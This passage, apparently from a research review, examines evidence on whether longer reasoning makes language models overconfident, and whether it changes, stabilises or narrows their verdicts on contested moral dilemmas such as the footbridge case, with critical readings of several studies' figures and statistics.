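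- On StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, neither figure changed much.
- On SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

On all five sets, more effort also led to more answers with 90% to 95% confidence, and a smaller share of those answers was correct.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by only 2 points for Claude.

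A well-calibrated model could also become more confident on questions it gets wrong, so this result doesn't prove that reasoning causes overconfidence. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. With more reasoning, it states 70% and gets 70 right. Its overconfidence gap is zero both times, but its confidence rises by ten points on the 30 questions it gets wrong both times. The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it includes right answers as well as wrong ones.

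The size of the effect differed between o3-mini and Claude, so its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another. With only two models, we can't tell which is more typical. Mei and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking out of this experiment because neither responded well enough to a specified reasoning budget.

Hiremath and Hiremath's data don't support the claim that longer reasoning causes overconfidence, though their paper is often the obvious citation for it because the title describes reasoning budgets as inducing overconfidence. They used 47 trick questions, such as how long a frog needs to get up a ten-metre wall if it climbs three metres each day and slips back two each night (eight days, not ten). Only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered at all four budgets. It has no special training in long reasoning, and the budgets were instructions that ranged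 from answering directly to exploring several approaches.

| Budget | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Implied average confidence | Reported ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The third column of numbers is the sum of the first two. Confidence rose only from 95.4% to 98.4% with reasoning, while accuracy rose by 28 points, so the gap between them halved. Changes in accuracy explain almost all of the changes in the gap, including the gap's increase at the medium budget.

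The claim of a harmful drift rests on the last column, and those values can't be right if they describe the same responses. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence gap but not in ECE, so

$$|\text{OG}| \leq \text{ECE},$$

and a gap of 49.3 points is incompatible with an ECE of 0.044.

The sample is also a problem, because only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable. Many lacked a readable answer or a numerical confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that unsure responses may be more likely to lack a number, in which case the usable ones would overstate the model's confidence. The study deserves very little weight as evidence either way.

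### When more reasoning doesn't produce more right answers

Longer reasoning should do badly on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, because a model that didn't learn a fact in training can't supply it by thinking for longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They ran 14 reasoning models, without access to search, on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models than the one people use now.

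For most of the models, accuracy stayed roughly flat. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and answered about the same share of questions correctly. But on SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

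Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know", so an attempted answer is a sign of confidence even though the study didn't ask models to state their confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one trace, the model tentatively guesses that something happened in 2005 and ends up fairly sure of that date, which is wrong.

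By contrast, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers after longer reasoning, mostly because they declined to answer more often rather than because they got more right. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model more or less likely to answer even when it has gained no new knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why accuracy stays flat. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, let $\hat{p}$ be the trained model, and let $\hat{R}$ be the response it gives after reasoning. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one thing tells us about another. Then

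$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \leq I(A; \hat{p} \mid c).$$

The reasoning comes entirely from the model, so the response can't contain more information about the right answer than the model already has. If there are $m$ equally likely candidates for the answer, the probability of error is at least

$$1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, which has 365 candidates, the first term in the numerator is zero. The model's error rate is then at least $1 - \log 2 / \log 365$, or about 88%, however long it reasons. The true error rate for a guess is higher because the bound is loose.

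The result limits only accuracy. It doesn't imply that the model will become more confident, which Zhao and colleagues present as an observation. It also limits accuracy much less when a model has the relevant information but hasn't yet worked out the consequences, as in a long calculation, where more reasoning can help a great deal.

In their last experiment, they gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

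Accuracy can even fall as reasoning gets longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when this happens. In one task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces got longer. In those traces, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

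In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 relied less on them and more on sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Giving it a few examples of students with known grades largely fixed this.

Gema and colleagues didn't measure confidence in these tasks, so their results aren't direct evidence of overconfidence. They show that accuracy can fall as models reason longer ($\Delta\text{Acc} < 0$), which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy unless confidence falls by at least as much. Accuracy does not usually fall this way. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, it stayed high however long the models reasoned.

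### Natural and forced length

Researchers can let a model decide how long to reason or push it towards a particular length, and the two approaches can give different results. Gema and colleagues used both. In the "controlled" version, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the "natural" version, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and compared the shortest with the longest.

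On the fruit-counting task with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% for its shortest natural traces and 30% for its longest, but there was no such decline in the controlled version. On logic puzzles, the decline with length was also stronger and more consistent in the natural version.

Comparing five responses to the same question that vary naturally in length controls for the question's difficulty, but it can't establish that length caused the errors. A model that makes a mistake early may reason for longer because it is trying to recover, in which case the mistake caused the length. Forcing the model to reason for longer or shorter avoids this problem but creates others. Adding "Wait" to a finished trace may suggest to the model that it has made a mistake, and a low token limit may cut off its reasoning partway through.

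Zhao and colleagues saw the second problem in Gemini 2.5. With budgets of a few hundred tokens, the model often couldn't finish its reasoning, and its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points when the budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens. A comparison of small budgets may therefore measure the effect of interrupting the reasoning rather than the effect of its length.

This largely reconciles the findings of Yoon and colleagues with those of Mei and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models that stopped on their own with models that hardly explored alternatives. Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that already explored alternatives. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that turning thinking on can still improve accuracy, but that the gains from adding more of it level off.

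### Judging how settled a question is

In the experiments described so far, models judged whether their own answers were right. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested something closer to the moral case by asking models how confident experts are in a statement. The statements came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and had models guess them.

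A model that guesses "high" for a finding that experts hold with low confidence presents an open question as settled. This is the same mistake as giving an unqualified verdict on the footbridge case, except that here researchers can count how often it happens.

Lacombe and colleagues varied the thinking budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On average, its guesses were 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In that test, the overestimate rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

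Accuracy didn't rise to match. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% without thinking to a peak of 45.0% at small budgets, a difference of ten statements. It then dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens, started to recover beyond 8,192, and was back at 41.7% at the maximum budget. On the cancer classifications, thinking reduced accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and it was 62.2% at the maximum.

Extrapolating from the rise in overconfidence would be a mistake. Lacombe and colleagues describe it as worsening with longer budgets, but the percentages they quote stop at 384 tokens, less than 2% of the largest budget. They may have picked that end point because the overestimate peaked there. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 often couldn't finish reasoning in this range, so interrupted traces could explain some of the rise. Accuracy partly recovers at large budgets, which fits that explanation.

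Reasoning models as a group weren't worse at this task. If we number the four labels from 0 to 3, the guesses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, were 0.07 too high on average, compared with 0.23 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.28 for GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. The same paper therefore reports two results that seem to conflict, since one reasoning model did better than ordinary models and another got worse when its reasoning budget increased.

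Nearly all the models overestimated how settled the science is, especially for findings with low or medium confidence. This is partly because of the scale, since any wrong guess about a "low" finding has to be too high. But these findings also most resemble contested moral questions, so a tendency to overstate their certainty would be a concern.

The analogy is imperfect because climate scientists often have low confidence when the evidence is thin, and more evidence might settle the matter, while philosophers who disagree about the footbridge case already have the same facts and arguments. The result is also more relevant to how models describe a moral debate than to how confident they are in their own verdicts.

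Search affected accuracy far more than longer reasoning did. With online search, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 48.7% to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of access to the right evidence. A simpler explanation may be that search turned up the answers, since the IPCC reports are public and print the confidence label at the end of each of these statements.

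Even so, looking something up is a sensible way to find out what experts think. A model can't work out the result of a survey of philosophers by reasoning about trolley problems for longer, but if it found PhilPeople's survey, it could report the split on the footbridge case correctly.

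## Do moral verdicts change or harden when a model thinks first?

Contested moral questions have no agreed answers, so experiments on them mostly compare the verdicts a model gives with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning could affect those verdicts in three ways. It could change them, so that a model calls pushing the man off the footbridge wrong without reasoning but permissible with it. It could make them more stable, so that the model gives the same verdict more often when asked again or in different words. Or it could make the model more confident, so that it rates its confidence higher or hedges less.

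Hardening would mean more stability or more confidence. Researchers have measured changes and stability several times, but have published very little on confidence.

### How often thinking changes the verdict

Madur ran the most direct test. He gave five models 100 short scenarios with thinking off and with thinking on, changing nothing else. Fifteen scenarios were trolley problems and similar cases, 25 covered themes such as loyalty, authority and purity, and 10 were current dilemmas such as autonomous weapons. The other 50 reworded a case or changed the kinds of people in it. He wrote the scenarios himself, and no panel of ethicists checked them. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and he compared the majority verdicts.

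| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts that flipped | Framework labels that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Models usually gave the same verdict after thinking. The two models that thought longest also changed their verdicts most often, but length doesn't fully explain the changes, since GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with 84 tokens of thinking while Gemini changed one with 532. Claude hardly reasoned, so we can learn almost nothing from its single change, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed some thinking.

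Some of these flips probably have nothing to do with thinking. Depending on the model and mode, the three answers to the same scenario disagreed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. If a model's verdicts were coin tosses on a few scenarios and fixed on the rest, seven such disagreements would mean about five flipped majority verdicts between two runs of the same mode. So DeepSeek's eight flips and Qwen's nine probably include some changes caused by thinking, but GPT-5.5's six might not. Running the thinking-off condition twice would have shown how many verdicts flip by chance.

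The last column of the table covers the label each model gave its own ethical framework, chosen from six options including "utilitarian" and "deontological" (judging acts by duties and rights). The labels changed more often than the verdicts for all five models, and Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. This may be right, but the labels also had more ways to change, since there were six of them and only two verdicts. The labels were also noisier, varying between repeated answers on 4 to 22 scenarios per model and mode.

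It is also unclear how well the labels describe the reasoning. Madur searched the traces for typical phrases, such as "greatest good" for utilitarianism and "mere means" for deontology, and checked whether the most common type of phrase matched the label. The two matched at least 90% of the time for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, 58% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 24% of the time for Claude. Claude's figure is based on 25 traces, because the other 261 contained none of the phrases.

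Flip rates don't show which way verdicts move. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) measured the direction with 640 variations of a scenario in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Where the groups differed in size, the researchers scored each model from 0, if it always saved the smaller group, to 1, if it always saved the larger one.

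Models scored 0.641 on average when they had to decide first and explain afterwards, and 0.792 when they reasoned step by step before deciding. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide at once rely more on associations with the people involved, such as a preference for one doctor over five criminals.

They also paired six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. The reasoning model scored higher in all six pairs, by 0.02 to 0.29. The ordinary models were also prompted to reason step by step, so the comparison is between long, trained reasoning and shorter, prompted reasoning. Two of the pairs compared a Qwen3 model with thinking off and on, and turning it on raised the score from 0.92 to 0.94 in one pair and from 0.95 to 1.00 in the other.

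A score of 1.00 means that the model saved the larger group almost every time, so its choices became more uniform as well as shifting in one direction. But the study left little room for models to show doubt in other ways. They had to pick a group, and Samway and colleagues retried up to ten times if a model refused or ignored the required format. The researchers also didn't ask the models how sure they were.

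*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* describes a similar shift towards consequentialist or rule-based choices in models with reasoning enabled. Its abstract gives no figures, so the paper adds little evidence.

### Agreement between models on disputed cases

With thinking off, the five models in Madur's experiment agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21, which included the footbridge case, consensual cannibalism, flag desecration and inheritance tax. Madur measured agreement by counting how many of the ten possible pairs of models gave the same verdict. A 4–1 split leaves six pairs in agreement, and a 3–2 split leaves four. The 21 disputed scenarios averaged 5.4 agreeing pairs, which implies fifteen 4–1 splits and six 3–2 splits.

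With thinking on, the average rose to 6.7. Agreement went up on ten scenarios, down on four and stayed the same on seven.

If models converge when they reason, a contested question could look more settled to anyone who consults several of them. But the evidence for convergence is weak. The rise in agreement has a p-value of 0.026, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 2.6% of the time if thinking had no effect. But Madur made roughly twenty comparisons, and that many would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average even if none of the effects were real. The usual correction (Bonferroni's) would require a p-value below about 0.0025, and Madur says the result does not survive correction.

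On the disputed scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. This measure of agreement between the models is 1 when they agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero, so agreement may not have changed.

Another problem is that the 21 scenarios were chosen because the models happened to disagree on them with thinking off. If verdicts vary at all from run to run, some of that disagreement will disappear when the models are asked again, whether or not they think first. For the same reason, some of the 79 unanimous scenarios should stop being unanimous, and four did.

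Counting all 100 scenarios avoids this selection effect. The models agreed in about 904 of 1,000 pairs with thinking off (790 on the unanimous scenarios and 114 on the disputed ones) and in about 914 with thinking on. Alpha for the whole set also barely changed, from 0.781 to 0.789. Thinking may still bring models together on hard cases, but this experiment provides only weak evidence of it.

It gives better evidence about where verdicts change. The flip rates add up to 25 flips, of which 21 were on disputed scenarios and only four were on scenarios where the models had been unanimous. Even on the disputed scenarios, thinking changed only about a fifth of the verdicts. Gemini's only flip was on a previously unanimous trolley case, so thinking did not change its lone verdict in favour of pushing the man off the footbridge.

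### Does thinking make verdicts more stable?

Ten of Madur's cases came in two wordings, and every model gave both wordings the same verdict for at least nine of the ten pairs, with thinking on or off. Turning thinking on reduced the number of matching pairs from ten to nine for Claude and DeepSeek and left it unchanged for the other three models. With only ten pairs, a difference of one is weak evidence that thinking makes verdicts less stable.

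Another ten cases each came in three versions, which varied details such as the characters' race, age or occupation. With thinking on, the number of cases on which DeepSeek's verdict differed between versions fell from three to one. It fell from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur treats this as an improvement in fairness. But in one of DeepSeek's inconsistent cases, the person who takes food from a supermarket is either an unemployed parent whose children haven't eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose pay is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. DeepSeek excused the first two and condemned the third. Most people would probably see a moral difference between them, so a model that treated all three alike would be more consistent but not obviously better.

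The effect on stability may depend on the dilemma. Himmelreich asked his four OpenAI models about the lever as well as the footbridge, in several wordings. The reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, favoured pulling the lever between 86% and 100% of the time for every wording. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, favoured it 14% of the time when the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", but 100% when the prompt described the case. It mostly responded to the shorter prompt by refusing to answer or by discussing the problem without taking a position.

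In the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models' answers were less stable than the other models' across prompt wordings. o3 favoured pushing the man 43% of the time when the prompt described the case and asked for advice, but only 9% of the time when it named the case and asked whether pushing was morally permissible. o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time with one wording and never with another.

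GPT-4o-mini, another ordinary model, answered consistently partly because it tended to say Yes. On most wordings, it said Yes to pulling the lever 100% of the time. When Himmelreich reversed the question, so that Yes meant *not* pulling the lever, it still said Yes 91% of the time. The two reasoning models never said Yes to the reversed version, so they seem to have followed the question better.

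These models differ in more than reasoning, and even an unchanged model's answers can change over time. GPT-4o favoured the lever 30% of the time on one prompt, but only 14% of the time on the same prompt nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. A researcher who tested a model with thinking off one week and on the next could mistake a shift like this for an effect of reasoning.

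Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested stability on a much larger scale, using their collection of Reddit posts about everyday conflicts. In the standard format, a model gave its verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. In another, it wrote the explanation first, which makes even an ordinary model reason a little before it answers.

The four ordinary models blamed only one party in 71.0% of their verdicts when the verdict came first and 67.2% when the explanation came first, so explaining first slightly softened their verdicts instead of hardening them. Moving the instructions had about twice as large an effect: when van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the verdict first but moved the instructions to the system prompt, one-sided blame rose to 78.8%.

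Many verdicts also changed in opposite directions, which the small net change doesn't show. On unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts differed between the two orders. The share ranged from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of these differences are ordinary variation, since the same models failed to give three identical verdicts in a row on 8.3% of posts.

They then ran four reasoning models on 1,200 posts, most of them edited, in three formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt. Changing the format flipped 19.4% of the verdicts, though models that worked through each conflict carefully should be less sensitive to it. The researchers had selected equal numbers of posts in which GPT-4.1 blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. Verdicts of shared blame or no blame are the least stable, so the rate would probably be lower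 on a typical sample.

A comparison with ordinary models on the same posts is more informative than the 19.4% on its own.

| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Same verdict in all three formats, reasoning | Same verdict in all three formats, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 61.3% | 58.6% |
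| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 59.6% |
| o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 58.9% |

Only the Claude row compares one model with thinking on and off, and its gain of 1.4 points is small enough to be chance. R1 is the reasoning version of V3, so that pair is also fairly well matched, and its gain is 2.7 points. The gain for o3-mini over GPT-4.1 is 19.5 points, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that those two models differ in more than reasoning. The reasoning model's verdicts are more stable in all four rows, so these results don't support the claim that reasoning makes verdicts less stable. The best-matched pairs suggest that reasoning makes them slightly more stable, if it has any effect.

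These comparisons turn reasoning on or off, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding more of it. In a pilot, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied o3-mini's reasoning effort setting between low, medium and high, and the verdict stayed the same on 17 of 20 posts. They took this to mean that the setting doesn't really control how deeply o3-mini reasons. It could equally mean that o3-mini reasoned for longer and reached the same conclusion.

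### Re-checking and ambiguous cases

Claude, R1 and QwQ show their reasoning traces, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva could search them for re-checking, which they call verification. A trace counted if it included a test of the model's own view, such as a question about whether that view was too harsh, or the best case for the person about to be blamed. Two people labelled a sample of traces, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the full set of nearly 10,000.

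Models re-checked in 45.8% of traces, and re-checking was associated with less stable verdicts. A model gave the same verdict in all three formats on 37.9% of the posts where it re-checked every time, compared with 76.2% of the posts where it never re-checked. Models also agreed with each other much less on the posts that prompted the most re-checking (24.6% compared with 81.7%).

This doesn't show that re-checking makes verdicts unstable, because an ambiguous post can cause both. Suppose that half of the posts are clear and half are ambiguous, and that re-checking has no effect on the verdict whatsoever:

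- On clear posts, models re-check 20% of the time, and their verdicts are stable 90% of the time.
- On ambiguous posts, they re-check 80% of the time, and their verdicts are stable 40% of the time.

Four-fifths of the re-checked cases are then ambiguous, so their verdicts are stable $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 50\%$ of the time. A fifth of the other cases are ambiguous, so their verdicts are stable $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 80\%$ of the time. The gap is 30 points, although re-checking has no effect on stability in this example. A similar gap could appear even if re-checking made verdicts slightly more stable.

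Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret re-checking as mostly a response to ambiguity. As evidence, they report that when one model re-checked on a post, other models did so on the same post 85.2% of the time. But the appendix gives the overall rate of re-checking as 85.6% of traces instead of 45.8%. If the higher rate is right, 85.2% is about what we would expect if re-checking didn't cluster on particular posts. The labelling instructions may have differed between the two analyses, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so we should treat the exact figures with caution.

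The appendix also separates strong re-checking, which could plausibly have changed the verdict, from weak re-checking, which is perfunctory. It classes 28.4% of traces as strong and 57.1% as weak. Half of Claude's traces contained strong re-checking, compared with 14% of QwQ's, and QwQ's verdicts changed more often than Claude's when the format changed (22.9% against 18.3%). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call QwQ's reasoning performative because it often cycles through alternatives without settling on a consistent conclusion. That description may be fair, but a comparison of three models that differ in many ways can't establish what effect re-checking has.

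A proper test would use the same posts, remove the re-checking from the traces, and have the model answer again. Yoon and colleagues edited traces in this way for factual questions, but none of the moral studies here did.

The traces suggest one reason why thinking might change so few verdicts. In 58.3% of them, the model had already taken a side within the first third of its analysis, before it had properly considered both parties. It may then have spent the rest of the trace mostly defending that side. Alternatively, these posts may have been easy and the model's first impression correct. The labels don't show which explanation is right.

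### Does thinking make the model more confident?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how confident the explanations sounded with a score they call **net epistemic stance**. It counts "boosters", such as *clearly*, *obviously* and *definitely*, subtracts "hedges", such as *seems*, *might*, *perhaps* and *unclear*, and adjusts for length:

$$\text{Net stance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}}$$

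A 120-word explanation with one booster and three hedges scores $100 \times (1 - 3)/120 = -1.67$. A higher score means more assertive language. The count skips a word if a negation comes shortly before it, so "not clearly" doesn't add a booster. It also leaves out *reasonable*, *understandable* and *valid*, because in 200 uses the researchers read, these words never expressed doubt.

The score is easy to reproduce, but it measures style more than moral uncertainty. It counts doubts about facts as hedges but doesn't count "Many thoughtful people would disagree," which a reader of a contested verdict would want to know.

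Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the score mainly to measure how retelling a post affected the ordinary models' explanations. Retelling it in the third person had the largest effect, raising the score by 0.082, which amounts to one more booster or one fewer hedge in about 1,200 words. That is too small a change for a reader to notice in a one-paragraph answer, though they call it substantial. They also counted hedges in the reasoning models' traces and explanations, but they didn't report whether the same model's explanations sounded more confident with thinking on than off.

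Madur came closest to collecting the evidence needed, because his prompt asked for a confidence rating with every answer. But his paper doesn't compare the ratings between modes. It mentions a separate confidence analysis among the released data files, and its appendix gives ratings only for single answers to two trolley cases.

Those few ratings don't closely follow the level of disagreement. Claude rated its confidence 3 on the lever, where all five models agreed, and 4 on the disputed footbridge, while Gemini gave both verdicts a 5. The full set of ratings, from 2,963 responses, could show whether thinking raises a model's stated confidence more on the 21 disputed scenarios than on the other 79.

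## Does reasoning narrow answers below the range of human opinion?

If people split evenly over a dilemma and a model gives the same verdict every time, the model's answers are narrower than human opinion. Language models often do this on contested questions. The evidence that extended reasoning narrows answers further is much weaker, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### How far models are from the human split

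*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 everyday dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dilemmas and 51,776 commenters' verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, came from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Because models may have seen the original posts in training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell them in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it never recognized as forum posts in three attempts. The version published in 2026 also reports that readers of the retellings and readers of the originals gave matching answers to questions about the story 86% to 92% of the time.

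They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts. They then compared the shares that called the behaviour acceptable:

$$\Delta = \bigl|P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\bigr|$$

The average difference was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models were close to people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most evenly divided ones.

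Very different patterns of answers can produce an average error of 0.25. The dilemmas are spread evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%, so a model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by about 0.25 on average, and so would a model that tossed a coin every time. The majority model would be off by about 0.05 where people agree most and 0.45 where they are most divided, while the coin-tosser would show the opposite pattern. The real models look more like the majority model, which suggests that their answers are too uniform. Giving the same answer every time would be enough to produce the gap on divided dilemmas, even if the models didn't judge hard cases badly.

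Russo and colleagues got the average difference down to 0.22 with a "council", which draws its answers from ten different models. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did slightly worse than just asking a GPT model. A council's range comes from disagreement between its members, so the range would shrink if thinking made models agree more. Madur's experiment is only weak evidence that thinking has this effect.

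The reasoning models in the study didn't give noticeably narrower answers than the others. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had average differences of 0.23 and 0.24, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't use extended reasoning. Setting randomness to zero had a larger effect, raising GPT-4o-mini's difference from 0.25 to 0.34.

The human standard comes from commenters on one forum, who aren't a sample of the public. The two versions of the paper also report opposite majorities, with 63% of comments favouring the narrator in the 2025 version and 63% going against the narrator in the 2026 version.

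### Fewer values, and a remedy

Models also gave a narrower set of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find expressions of values in each explanation, then grouped the 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for models and people, so the models raised the considerations people usually raise but rarely the less common ones.

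This compares models with a crowd. Dozens of commenters together bring up dozens of concerns, but each may mention only one or two, so the result doesn't show that a model considers fewer values than a typical person does.

The study's remedy, **Dynamic Moral Profiling**, puts some of the crowd's variety into the prompts. It starts with $G_0$, the frequency of each of the 60 values in all the human explanations. It then fits a distribution $G_t$ for each topic $t$:

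$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10. It controls how closely each topic's distribution has to follow the overall frequencies. For each dilemma, they draw one value profile from the topic's distribution for every human verdict. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1. They include one profile in each prompt and ask the model to use it to judge the dilemma.

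The average difference fell from 22 percentage points with the council to 8, and from 31 to 5 on low-consensus dilemmas. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The detail in the 60 values seems to matter, because profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, didn't improve on the earlier methods.

These are large improvements, but the researchers built the profiles from the same body of comments they used to score the results. A fairer test would use dilemmas whose comments played no part in building the profiles. The method also did better on divided dilemmas than on average, so its errors must be larger where people agree more. It may be creating some disagreement on questions most people consider easy.

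It also wouldn't reveal people's disagreement to a user who asks only once. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see a single reply and suggest combining several perspectives in one answer.

### Decisive answers in Moral Machine dilemmas

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured how decisive models are before they write any reasoning. The researchers used scenarios based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They tested 32 open models on nine kinds of choice, including more people or fewer, young or old, and people or pets, with 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

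The researchers began each model's answer with the word "Case" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. If $p$ is the larger probability, their measure of confidence is $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty.

Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of choice. Most Gemma models were very decisive about everything, while Llama models tended to be less decisive. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to where people are divided, though it wasn't always too high.

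As a remedy, Kwon and colleagues tried attention dropout, which randomly disables 5% or 10% of the connections a model uses to relate words to each other. At 10%, 24 of the 32 models made choices closer to human preferences, and seven made choices further from them. The distance from human preferences fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama-3.1-70B but rose slightly for Qwen3-32B.

They attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their own measurements don't really support this. They split the uncertainty in a model's choices $Y$ across scenarios $X$ into two parts:

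$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X; Y)$$

The first part, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the model's average uncertainty about each scenario. The second part, $I(X; Y)$, measures how much its choice varies from one scenario to another. Dropout increased the second part but barely changed the first, so on average the models were about as sure of their choice in each scenario as before.

For example, a model that gives Case 1 a probability of 90% in every scenario has a total uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If it instead gives Case 2 a probability of 90% in half of the scenarios, the total rises to 1 bit, although the model is just as confident in each scenario. Dropout may therefore have helped by weakening fixed biases, such as a preference for the first option, rather than by making models less confident in each scenario. Kwon and colleagues warn that dropout also makes decisions more variable, which could be dangerous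 when the stakes are high.

### Predicting how annotators will divide

To isolate the effect of reasoning, we need to compare similar models with and without it. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using three tasks in which several people had labelled each item: deciding whether a post is hate speech, what emotion a post expresses, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful.

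They compared ordinary models answering directly, the same models with chain-of-thought prompting, and reasoning models built on the same base models. They tested these three setups with five model sizes, two ways of getting a distribution, and prompts with or without worked examples, leaving out six of the 60 combinations because they would have cost too much. In the main experiments, they gave each model the annotators' guidelines and asked what percentage of annotators would choose a label.

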